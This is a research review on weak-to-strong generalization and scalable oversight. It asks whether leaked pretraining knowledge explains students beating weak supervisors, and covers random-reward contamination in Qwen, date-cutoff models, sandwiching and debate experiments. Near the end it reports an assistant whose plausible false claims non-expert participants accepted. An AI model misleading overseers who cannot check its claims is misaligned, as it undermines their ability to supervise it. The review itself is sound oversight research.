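In one theoretical model, pretraining gives the student a "warm start". The model treats pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data varies most. If this direction is close enough to the correct one, training on weak labels pulls the student towards the right answer more strongly than the supervisor's errors push it away. The student's error then shrinks towards a floor. Part of the floor depends on the size of the training steps, and the rest grows with the square of the bias that the supervisor's errors introduce.

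The proof guarantees success only if the student starts within a few degrees of the correct direction, between 0.6 and 6.1 depending on the form of the model. In simulations, starts up to about 50 degrees away also worked. The theory represents pretraining as principal component analysis, which uses no labels, so pretraining contains no answers. It is still necessary because it picks out a pattern in the data that happens to matter for the task. A superhuman system could in principle get such a warm start from data that no person had explained. The theory assumes, but does not prove, that the patterns that stand out in the system's data would match what people want from it.

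Awano and Suzuki's theorem, described in the first section, does not show whether leakage occurred, for a similar reason. Its result is the same whether the model learned the relevant *s*-dimensional subspace from textbooks or inferred it independently.

The theorem also gives a threshold for how far pretraining must narrow the search. The weak-to-strong method needs about *s* to the power 3/2 examples, while any method that draws its examples evenly from the full space needs at least about *d*. The theorem therefore guarantees an advantage only when *s* is below *d* to the power 2/3. If *d* is 10,000, the guarantee requires pretraining to have narrowed the search to fewer than about 460 dimensions. If pretraining narrowed it only to 1,000, the bound is more than 30,000 examples and the advantage is no longer guaranteed.

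In Awano and Suzuki's simulation, with *d* at 1,024 and *s* at 128, the parts of the student devoted to the task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction after 10,000 steps. Ordinary finetuning on correct labels had not reached that level after 20 million steps. The two methods also used different inputs. The weak-to-strong student trained on inputs that it generated itself, most of which lay in the right subspace, while ordinary finetuning used inputs from the whole space. Pretraining thus gave the student both a better starting point and more relevant examples. Awano and Suzuki suggest that the extra training on conversations in Burns and colleagues' reward modeling experiment also worked by concentrating the student on relevant inputs.

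Both theories treat weak supervision as a way to draw out something that the student has and the supervisor lacks. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can also beat its supervisor without this advantage. In a talk on the paper, Dong and colleagues contrast a student that has "brand-new knowledge unknown to human" supervisors with one that uses existing knowledge more efficiently, and their theory is about the second kind.

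In their model, both supervisor and student can do the task almost perfectly, and the supervisor makes mistakes only because it learned from a small number of noisy labels. Their example is identifying the make of a car. The supervisor relies on the shape of the body, which takes many features to describe, and the student relies on the logo, which takes few. When noise in the supervisor's training makes it misjudge some shapes, its mistakes have little to do with logos, so they act like random errors in the student's training and average out over many examples.

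The size of the gain depends on four numbers. Let *w* be the number of dimensions the supervisor's features occupy, *s* the number the student's occupy, *o* the overlap between them, and *N* the number of weak labels. The student's error from noise, as a fraction of the supervisor's, is

(*o* + (*s*/*N*)(*w* − *o*)) / *w*

More labels reduce only the second term. In the overlap, the student inherits all of the supervisor's errors. Dong and colleagues ran simulations with *w* at 200 and *s* at 100. With an overlap of 10 and 10,000 weak labels, the fraction is (10 + 0.01 × 190)/200, or about 0.06, so the student removes 94% of the supervisor's error. With an overlap of 90, the fraction is about 0.46. If other sources of error are negligible, PGR, measured in error rather than accuracy, is at least 0.94 in the first case and 0.54 in the second. Both would count as strong results even though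 the student uses no knowledge that was unavailable to the supervisor.

Dong and colleagues found the same tendency in real data when the task was to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces. They kept the student fixed and varied the supervisor, and PGR was higher when the student's and supervisor's features overlapped less.

If this accounts for part of Burns and colleagues' results, that part is not evidence that leaked or latent knowledge was elicited. Pretraining would still matter, because good pretraining tends to reduce the number of dimensions a model needs for a task, but it would contribute efficient features rather than answers. The gain would carry over to superhuman systems only where people's errors behave like noise, because averaging does not remove a mistake that the supervisor would make again with a fresh set of training labels. In Dong and colleagues' simulations,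 the student could fail to beat its supervisor once noise no longer dominated the error.

### Rewards that carry no information

Research on mathematics provides a much more extreme test of how much a model can achieve with its prior knowledge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely. In 2025, Shao and colleagues replaced the correct rewards with random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a collection of 500 problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

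Random supervision produced almost three quarters of the improvement. The effect was largely confined to one family of models and to older tests. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's pretraining data contained leaked answers. They could not search the data because it is not public, so they gave the model only the first 60% of each problem and checked whether it could write the rest word for word and whether it then gave the right answer. They ran the same test on LiveMathBench, a collection released in 2025, after the model's release.

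| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: completes the problem exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gives the right answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench: completes the problem exactly | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench: gives the right answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The difference between Qwen's results on the old and new problems is very hard to explain unless it had seen much of MATH-500 in training. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems of any length, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen on them. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse.

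They conclude that contamination, not general mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards. The role of contamination is well supported for MATH-500, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence for ruling out mathematical strength. Evaluating a long string of fractions and powers is a different skill from solving a word problem, so a model that is good at word problems without having memorized them might also fail to benefit from random rewards on arithmetic.

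Part of the apparent gain came from overcoming the prompt format rather than from recall. Qwen's base model did much worse on questions in a chat format. Wu and colleagues found that much of the improvement during training only restored the score the model would have had without that format before training. As with the chess puzzles, a poorly chosen baseline made the training look more useful than it was.

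Other researchers dispute how much of the measured success contamination explains. *Checking the Checkers* describes two rival accounts. In one, a limit on the size of each training step happens to strengthen the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. In the other, random rewards help any sufficiently strong model, including some outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to changes in how varied the model's outputs are. It argues that its training problems did not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. Even so, the test problems could have appeared in the model's pretraining data.

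*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a maths problem. The two versions had sharply different effects on accuracy in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts contained no problem whose answer the models could have recalled, so random rewards must be able to act on something more general, such as a tendency to set out mathematical work.

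Leaked answers were not always easy to elicit. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines why a model that had memorised the test did not score higher before further training. If the model needed that training to produce the memorised answers, then a low zero-shot score does not prove that a test is free of leakage.

These results do not transfer directly to weak-to-strong experiments. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does, so even a random reward may reinforce useful behavior. Finetuning on labels trains the model to reproduce those labels, so a student trained on random labels should end up guessing. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments therefore cannot have improved in quite the same way as Qwen.

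The confidence loss comes closer, because it trains the student partly on its own answers. EleutherAI warns about a related procedure in which each new copy of the student learns from the previous copy's labels. After many rounds, the student might settle on whatever distinction is most salient to it, even if it is unrelated to the task. On a test full of familiar questions, the most salient distinction is probably the correct one, so the test would overstate how well the method works.

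Although the studies that *Checking the Checkers* reviews disagree in places, they support the warning that tests older than the model can make any reward look useful. Burns and colleagues' 22 language tasks use datasets published between 2013 and 2020, before GPT-4 came out in 2023. Wu and colleagues' partial-question test requires only the model and the questions, so researchers could apply it to the open models in EleutherAI's replication and compute PGR separately for the questions that the student can complete from memory.

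## Does weak supervision work when pretraining held no answers?

A photograph of a spaniel isn't labeled "spaniel" unless somebody adds the label, so researchers can pretrain an image model without showing it any answers. This is close to impossible with text from the web. Burns and colleagues used such an image model in the one experiment they considered free of pretraining leakage.

### A student that saw no labels

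The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the task was to classify photographs from ImageNet, which people have sorted into 1,000 categories. The students were two models trained with DINO, a method that researchers at Facebook published in 2021. DINO trains a network to give matching outputs for differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture, without using category labels.

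Burns and colleagues froze the DINO models and fitted linear probes to them, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images. They tested the probes on another 10,000.

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

ViT-B/8, the stronger of the two models, has a PGR of (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6/18.3, or 0.415. It gained more points than ResNet-50, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher.

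Plain finetuning on the language tasks gave PGRs in the same range. If leaked answers had produced most of the language result, a student with no answers in its pretraining should have done far worse. The experiment is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the leakage argument.

The comparison is loose, though. With 1,000 categories, the supervisor's mistakes can be spread across many wrong answers and partly cancel out, whereas every mistake on a two-way question gives the same wrong answer. That makes AlexNet's errors easier to overcome than a language model's errors on yes-or-no questions. Using probes is probably a smaller problem, since Burns and colleagues found that probes and full finetuning gave qualitatively similar results on language tasks.

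Burns and colleagues say that DINO's knowledge of the task is latent and that the leakage problem does not arise. DINO did train without labels, but it trained on ImageNet's own training set, about 1.3 million photographs that had still been selected to fit ImageNet's categories. ImageNet's creators chose the categories in advance, searched the web for pictures of each, and paid people to confirm that every picture matched its category.

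How people selected ImageNet's photographs affects what a model can learn from them. Most of the photographs have one main object that fills much of the frame, so two crops of a picture usually show the same thing, and DINO's training depends on that. ImageNet also has well over a hundred dog categories, so a network that has to tell its training pictures apart will learn a lot about breeds. It would learn little about them from a camera left running in a street. A collection sorted by people implicitly contains their supervision, so training on it still counts as leakage by Burns and colleagues' definition.

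The experiment thus rules out leaked answers and leaked tasks, but something very like leaked concepts remains. Researchers could measure how much the selection of DINO's training pictures contributes by removing a hundred categories from them and computing PGR on those categories alone. They could also use a student trained on pictures nobody had sorted. Burns and colleagues report neither comparison.

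### Students with no pretraining at all

In theory, a student can beat its teacher without any pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks. The first layer computes fixed random features of the input, and training sets only the weights with which the second layer adds them up. The student has many more features than the teacher.

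The teacher trains on correct labels with unlimited data, so its only errors come from having too few features. The student starts with all its weights at zero, trains on the teacher's predictions, and stops before it fits them completely. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, extend the analysis and describe what the student has learned at each moment. The teacher's predictions split into independent components, and the student learns each one at its own speed, ψ. After training for a time *t*, it has learned a fraction

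1 − e^(−ψ*t*)

of that component. Suppose the correct part of the labels has a speed of 1 and the teacher's errors a speed of 0.01. At *t* = 5 the student has learned 99% of the correct part and 5% of the errors. If training goes on forever it learns all of both, and ends up exactly as wrong as its teacher.

The gain is limited, because if the teacher's squared error is ε, as a fraction of everything there is to learn, the student's squared error cannot fall below about ε². In the simplest case, the target has a single speed, and a teacher with a squared error of 0.1 underestimates the true signal by 10%. This contributes 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error, and the remaining 0.09 is spurious signal the teacher added. Stopping early can keep the student from learning the spurious signal, but the student cannot tell from the labels that they understate the true signal.

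In that case the student finishes at an error of about 0.01. A student this wide would have made no error if trained on correct labels, so PGR computed from error is (0.1 − 0.01)/0.1, or 0.9. That would look like nearly perfect elicitation even though the student had nothing to elicit.

Oliveira and Paquette show that the student reaches the ε² limit when the target has a single degree of complexity. For the standard type of network they study, the proof relies on an approximation that they support with simulations. When the target mixes several degrees, each part can require a different stopping time, and the student may then fall short of the limit. The right time to stop also depends on how complex the target is, which a supervisor of a superhuman system might not know. Burns and colleagues' rule of stopping when the student did best on correct labels also required information that such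 a supervisor might not have.

A network with no pretraining still has a form of prior knowledge if it learns some patterns faster than others. The student can then outperform its teacher only if the truth is among the patterns it learns fast. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces early stopping with a limit on the student's resources and finds a gain in the same kind of network, but it also places the whole target in the directions where the data vary most. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) describe three ways a student can outperform its teacher. It can correct a teacher that was too loosely constrained, have constraints better suited to the task, or, in the only case that needs pretraining, combine easy patterns from the teacher with hard ones it learned earlier.

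Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, reach a more surprising result, though they assume pretraining has already happened. They represent each example as a long list of random numbers, which they call an idealised version of pretrained features. A few features vary much more than the rest, and the correct label depends on just one of these. The weak model uses a subset of the same features, in which the important ones stand out less.

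In this setting, the student can become almost perfectly accurate from weak labels that are barely better than coin tosses, provided it gets enough of them. The weak model's rule points mostly in wrong directions but has a small component in the right one. The right direction stands out in the student's features, so training amplifies that component. The student could have copied the weak model exactly, so an inability to represent the errors doesn't explain its success. In some cases it succeeds where a student trained on a smaller number of correct labels would do no better than chance.

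This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues, who call pretraining essential and whose earliest checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors. They discuss the conflict in an appendix and restrict their claim to large language models. They say gains without pretraining are possible under particular assumptions about the student's size or how it trains. They also count Wu and Sahai's work among the studies that rely on pretraining.

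Yao and colleagues' theory concerns targets with no simple trend and a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, while Medvedev and colleagues give their student unlimited data. These assumptions are so different that both results can be true. The narrower claim is also the one the checkpoints support, and "essential" is too strong a word for it.

As with Dong and colleagues' theory, a positive PGR alone is weak evidence of elicitation, because these proofs assume only that the truth is easy for the student to learn. Pretraining on human text is one of several ways to make it easy.

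### Facts that nobody stated

The leakage argument also assumes that latent knowledge is harder to bring out than knowledge the model has read. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can state such knowledge at all. In one experiment, they finetuned a model only on distances between well-known cities and an unnamed city identified by a number. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about it, without first writing out any reasoning. Models finetuned only on the results of individual coin flips could report that a coin was biased, and models finetuned only on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function that linked them.

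The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex structures. It also relied on familiar material. Pretraining had already covered Paris extensively, so only the link between Paris and the number was latent. In this respect, the task resembles asking whether line 600,000 of a program contains a fault, since the concept of a fault is common even though the particular fact is new.

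Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found a case in which unfamiliarity made a large difference. They taught models pairs of invented facts, such as that one made-up person is married to another and that the second was born in a certain city. The models failed to say where the first person's spouse was born when they had learned the two facts from separate documents and had to combine them without written reasoning. They could succeed when one fact was real and they already knew it from pretraining.

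Unstated facts seem harder to elicit than stated ones, at least when a model must answer immediately. Letting the model write out intermediate steps helps a great deal, which suggests that the difficulty depends on the elicitation method as well as the knowledge. These experiments tested whether a model can report an unstated fact when asked directly. None used weak labels, so they don't show whether a weak supervisor's flawed labels would elicit an unstated fact as fully as one from a textbook. To test this, researchers need student models whose pretraining they control.

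### Removing a topic

The most direct approach is to delete a subject from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this to make open models safer, pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. They then finetuned the models on up to 300 million tokens about the subject to test how well the filtering held. The models stayed largely ignorant of it, and the filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. The models could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt.

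A filter like this removes leaked answers, most leaked tasks, and concepts that occur mainly in the deleted text. General ideas such as infection or dose remain, and a model may be able to rebuild some of the removed material from scattered hints. The main expense is pretraining a second model from scratch, because a fair comparison requires one student whose pretraining data included the topic and one whose data did not.

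The larger problem for weak-to-strong research is that filtering tends to destroy the knowledge altogether. A student that has never read anything about viruses will do badly on virology questions even with correct labels. Its ceiling falls, perhaps to the supervisor's level, and PGR then means very little. A useful filter would delete statements of a fact but leave the evidence for it. For example, it could remove every sentence saying that a medicine causes headaches but keep posts by individual patients who mention getting headaches while taking it. The student could still work out the fact without having read it.

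### Models that stop at a date

A cutoff date removes far more than a topic filter can, since nobody in 1913 had written about penicillin, computers or the structure of DNA. Several groups have built models this way. The largest in English is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained the 7-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) does the same for Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) for classical Chinese.

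Some model families also have closely spaced training cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists ChronoGPT, with one checkpoint for each year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT, twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. Their developers wanted to test financial and other forecasts using models that had not been trained on later data. Such families suit leakage research well because an event from 2015 falls within the training data of the 2016 model but not the 2014 model, and the two are otherwise almost the same.

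Keeping later text out of the training data is hard. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and later editors' notes from their scanned books. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes other ways later text gets in, such as a 1960 preface in a 1925 book or a wrong date in a library catalogue. Talkie correctly names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and lists laws from his time in office, despite a classifier meant to catch such text.

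Later knowledge can also enter after pretraining. Talkie's developers used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers while training it to follow instructions. To avoid such contamination, Luo and colleagues built their training answers from historical passages, each using only words from its passage and a short list of function words. To check the cutoff, they measured how surprising 2,344 historical events were to each model. Events after the cutoff were more surprising to the date-limited models, while a modern Llama model's surprise stayed fairly flat across the centuries. This is good evidence that the cutoff holds on average, but a single leaked page could still contain the answer to a test question.

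The main drawback is reduced ability. Luo and colleagues compared models on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions, and on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
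| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on any of these tests, so TypewriterLM has learned very little of the material ARC-Challenge covers. A weak-to-strong experiment needs a student that clearly outperforms its supervisor when both are trained on correct labels, and with a date-limited student there may be hardly any performance gap to recover.

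Missing knowledge is only part of the reason. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the performance gap between the two models. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the rest comes from poor scans and differences in subject matter. According to The Decoder, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computation, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

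Results from outside tests are also mixed. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, Talkie's conversational version struggled even to fill in missing words, but it beat the other open models and GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting. When a model is this hard to question, a low score may reflect its training to follow instructions more than its knowledge.

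A cutoff has the same weakness as the topic filter, because a model trained only on text from before 1913 has no latent knowledge of events in 1936. The exception is knowledge that follows from what people had already written. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether a model can arrive at inventions and discoveries from after its cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935. In an early experiment, they gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example Python programs and 100 attempts at each new problem. The correct answers were all single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting letters, and it produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

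Nobody had explicitly given the model that knowledge, but it is still a very small step. A cutoff also removes almost none of the concepts that matter most for alignment. People wrote at length about honesty, harm, cruelty and good advice long before 1913, so a student trained only on text from before that year would still have those concepts when judging whether an answer is honest or helpful.

### Invented facts and proteins

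Researchers can guarantee that no answer has leaked by making the answers up. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) did this in *TOFU*, a benchmark for making models forget, which has 20 questions about each of 200 fictitious authors. Invented facts are easy to produce and give researchers full control over a model's exposure to them. However, the concepts are all familiar, since a fictitious author still has a birthplace, parents and a favourite genre. Facts that researchers add by finetuning may also behave differently from ones that appeared many times in pretraining.

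Using an unfamiliar language removes a little more pretraining knowledge. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) uses Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers and virtually no presence on the web, and a model has to learn its words and grammar from a single book. This removes leaked answers and translation examples in that language, and an invented language would remove them with certainty. Neither removes what the model already knows about the ideas in the sentences, and both require someone to write the book.

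Protein sequences come closest to pretraining data that also lacks human concepts. Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023) trained the ESM-2 models, the largest with 15 billion parameters, to fill in hidden parts of these sequences. The input is a string of letters standing for amino acids, with no text about what the protein does, yet the models pick up information about its three-dimensional structure. A weak-to-strong experiment could train the student on a simple model's guesses about whether a mutation damages a protein, then check the student's predictions against laboratory measurements.

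A student pretrained only on protein sequences would have no leaked answers or tasks, and no concepts from human writing. But its data would still be shaped by selection. Proteins found in nature mostly work, because organisms with broken ones tend to die out. Evolution has selected the sequences somewhat as people selected the pictures in ImageNet, though not to match human categories. The laboratory measurements are also expensive, and a good result on mutations would be only weak evidence that weak supervision works for judging whether a model's advice is honest.

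### A comparison with equal ceilings

Filtering and cutoff dates both tend to lower the ceiling along with the leakage. Invented facts avoid this, because researchers can vary how a model learns a fact while keeping what it learns the same. An experiment could work as follows:

1. Invent 8,000 plants, each with a name and a short description, and decide by coin toss which are poisonous. Give the plants leaves of two colours, so that guessing from the colour is right 60% of the time.
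2. Choose half of the plants at random to be exposed. Write documents that state whether each of these is poisonous. For the unexposed half, write only accounts of meals, in which particular people eat the plant and do or don't fall ill, and never draw the conclusion.
3. Mix the documents into the later pretraining of an open model. Pretrain a second copy with the two halves exchanged, so that every plant is exposed in one copy and unexposed in the other.
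4. Finetune each copy on correct labels, separately for exposed and unexposed plants. In pilot runs, adjust the number of documents per plant until both ceilings are about 90%.
5. Train a small supervisor that sees only the descriptions. It should learn the rule about leaf colour and score about 60% on both kinds of plant.
6. Finetune fresh copies of the student on the supervisor's labels, with 2,000 plants of each kind, and test them on the other 2,000.

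The supervisor and ceiling scores now match across the two conditions, so any difference in PGR must come from the student. As in the earlier example of a mixed test, the PGRs could be 1.0 and 0.4 if leakage misleads, or 0.7 on both kinds of plant if it is harmless. With 2,000 test plants of each kind, the margin of error on the difference between the two student scores would be about 2.5 percentage points, or 0.08 in PGR, so the experiment could easily distinguish these outcomes. Researchers should still repeat it with several random seeds and neighbouring checkpoints, because Wen and colleagues found that models can change considerably late in pretraining.

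The supervisor's errors are deliberately easy to copy. A student that learns the rule about leaf colour and ignores everything it read will score 60%, which is a PGR of zero. Errors like these make the test harder, and probably more realistic, than random errors would.

Both kinds of plant involve the familiar idea of poison, so this version compares leaked answers with latent ones while keeping the concept constant. A second version could use a property with no ordinary name, such as making people ill only if they eat the plant on two consecutive days. The exposed documents would name and define the property, and the unexposed ones would describe only the meals.

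## Do sandwiching experiments with people avoid the leak?

The experiments so far use a small model or a simple network as the supervisor. Sandwiching puts people in that role, which is more realistic. But the system they supervise is still a language model trained on a great deal of expert writing, and Cotra's rule was that neither experts nor their data should enter any part of the training process.

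### What makes a sandwiching project valid

A follow-up post on the forum where Cotra published her proposal lists four things a sandwiching project needs:

1. A trusted measure of success, such as the verdicts of experts or some other source of right answers.
2. A model that can outperform the people who label its training data.
3. Room for improvement. Simple methods should fall well short, mainly because they train the model towards the wrong goal and not because it lacks ability.
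4. A plausible plan for doing better than the simple methods.

Researchers can meet the second requirement by choosing non-expert labelers, or by limiting how long labelers can think or how much they can read. The post's writer found such limits a slightly strained analogy for superhuman AI. Non-expert labelers seemed more promising to the writer, because using them might resemble a future in which models have concepts that people lack. The resemblance is limited, though, because a layperson who lacks a concept from tax law can look up an explanation that a tax lawyer has already given.

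None of the four requirements concerns where the model's ability came from, so a project can satisfy all of them and still break Cotra's rule. Requiring a trusted measure makes leakage more likely, because someone must be able to tell which answers are right, and in established fields most of what experts can verify has already been published. Researchers can avoid this only if the answers are discovered after pretraining, for example through a new laboratory measurement.

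The post's own example was a model that answers questions about a long document while each labeler sees only about 200 tokens of it (roughly 150 words). The writer gave this project full marks for its measure, because people who read the whole document can grade the answers. It got three out of five for the model's superiority, which would come only from labelers not being able to read the whole document, and two out of five for room to improve.

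### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried both kinds of handicap in 2022, in the first test of sandwiching with a language model. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited ten participants, five for each of two sets of multiple-choice questions.

MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. Many of the questions require specialist knowledge that the participants lacked. QuALITY tests comprehension of short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants could have answered its questions after a careful reading, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but they had only five minutes. The assistant had the whole story in its conversation.

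Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and then a different 100 alone, without web search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
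| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

With the model's help, individual participants closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. These figures resemble PGR but are not the same measure, because the ceiling comes from people working without the model. The MMLU ceiling is also a guess at how a committee of experts would do.

The results leave out one participant from each group. The design requires non-experts who do worse than the model, but without the model's help, one of these two scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, well above the model's best results. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing them makes it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help.

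The experiment clearly breaks Cotra's rule, because participants saw the correct answer after every question and could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Supervisors of a superhuman system would have no such feedback. The feedback probably taught participants little about the subject matter, since the questions were so varied, and accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But a participant could still have learned within the first ten questions when to trust the assistant, and comparing the halves would mostly miss that.

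Bowman and colleagues did not train the assistant during the experiment, so it could not learn from expert data through finetuning. Any knowledge it had of the exam subjects came from earlier training, and they expected it to draw on "significant domain knowledge from pretraining" that the participants lacked.

### Why exam questions leak

MMLU consists of exam questions, and exams test what courses have taught. Every concept in those questions is therefore defined in some textbook, and usually in hundreds, which makes MMLU a very clear case of leaked concepts.

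Suppose a participant has to answer an accounting question about whether "first in, first out" or "last in, first out" stock valuation gives the higher reported profit when prices are rising. A participant who has never heard of either method can ask the assistant, which will explain that the first counts the oldest goods as sold first. The participant can then work out that these goods were the cheapest to buy, so the method shows lower costs and a higher profit.

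Bowman and colleagues' participants worked in much this way, in effect using the assistant as an interactive textbook. They found it useful to ask for definitions and individual facts before asking for help with the whole question. They came to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

Textbooks contain expert knowledge along with explanations for beginners, and the participants needed those explanations. A model that had discovered something new in accounting would have no such explanation to draw on. It would have to invent one that a layperson could follow, and MMLU does not test whether a model can do that.

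Sandwiching tasks have leaked too. Bowman and colleagues list as a limitation that multiple-choice questions like theirs are fairly common on the web, so the model had, to some extent, received supervised training for the task. It is harder to tell whether the answers leaked. The model scored 57% when asked directly, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the answer key, but the research on random rewards showed that a plain question does not always bring out what a model has memorised.

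Leakage cannot explain everything in the table. The assistant had the same pretraining whether it worked alone or with people, yet people using it beat its best solo result by about ten points on both sets. On MMLU, participants found it helpful to cross-examine the assistant by restarting the conversation, asking about each option in a separate true-or-false question, and looking for contradictions. On QuALITY, where time was short, they asked for quotations and searched the story for terms the assistant had mentioned. These results are evidence that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. But cross-examination relies on the assistant being mostly right about single facts, and the assistant might be much less reliable on facts that nobody had written down. Checking quotations also requires a text to check them against.

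The participants also had trouble telling when they had succeeded. On the 84 MMLU questions where their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, they were right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible false claims because they knew too little to check them. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of non-experts evaluating an untrusted model, warns that people are more likely to defer inappropriately to a system they believe knows more than they do.

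### Hiding the text from the judge

The QuALITY questions depend much less on textbooks, because the answers come from a story that the model reads during the experiment. Debate researchers go further by hiding the story from the supervisor altogether. In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides who is right. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

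Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used people in every role, including members of New York University's debate team. Debaters read a science-fiction story from QuALITY and could show the judge short, verified quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They rarely had any idea of the answer beforehand, as their opening estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. By the end, they had seen an average of 3.5% of the story.

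The same study found no benefit from debate over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, with judges scoring 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and was poor at arguing for wrong answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive.

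| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The stories are in the public domain and freely available online, so Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 probably saw them in pretraining. This isn't a problem when GPT-4 is a debater, since debaters are supposed to know the story. But a model acting as judge might remember the story instead of relying on the debate. Khan and colleagues' "no help" condition can be used to check for this, because the judge sees only the question and the two possible answers. Model judges scored 48% in this condition, no better than guessing.

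The check is incomplete because a quotation could lead a model to recall a story when the question alone did not. Qwen could finish many test problems after seeing their opening words. But debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and models, and the people are unlikely to have remembered obscure stories, so recall isn't needed to explain the gain.

Hiding the text thus works well against leaked answers. The task is also harder than looking up a stated fact, because Michael and colleagues kept only questions that require more than a sentence or two of context. Khan and colleagues' human judges got no feedback on their answers after the initial training, so they come closer to following Cotra's rule than Bowman and colleagues' participants did.

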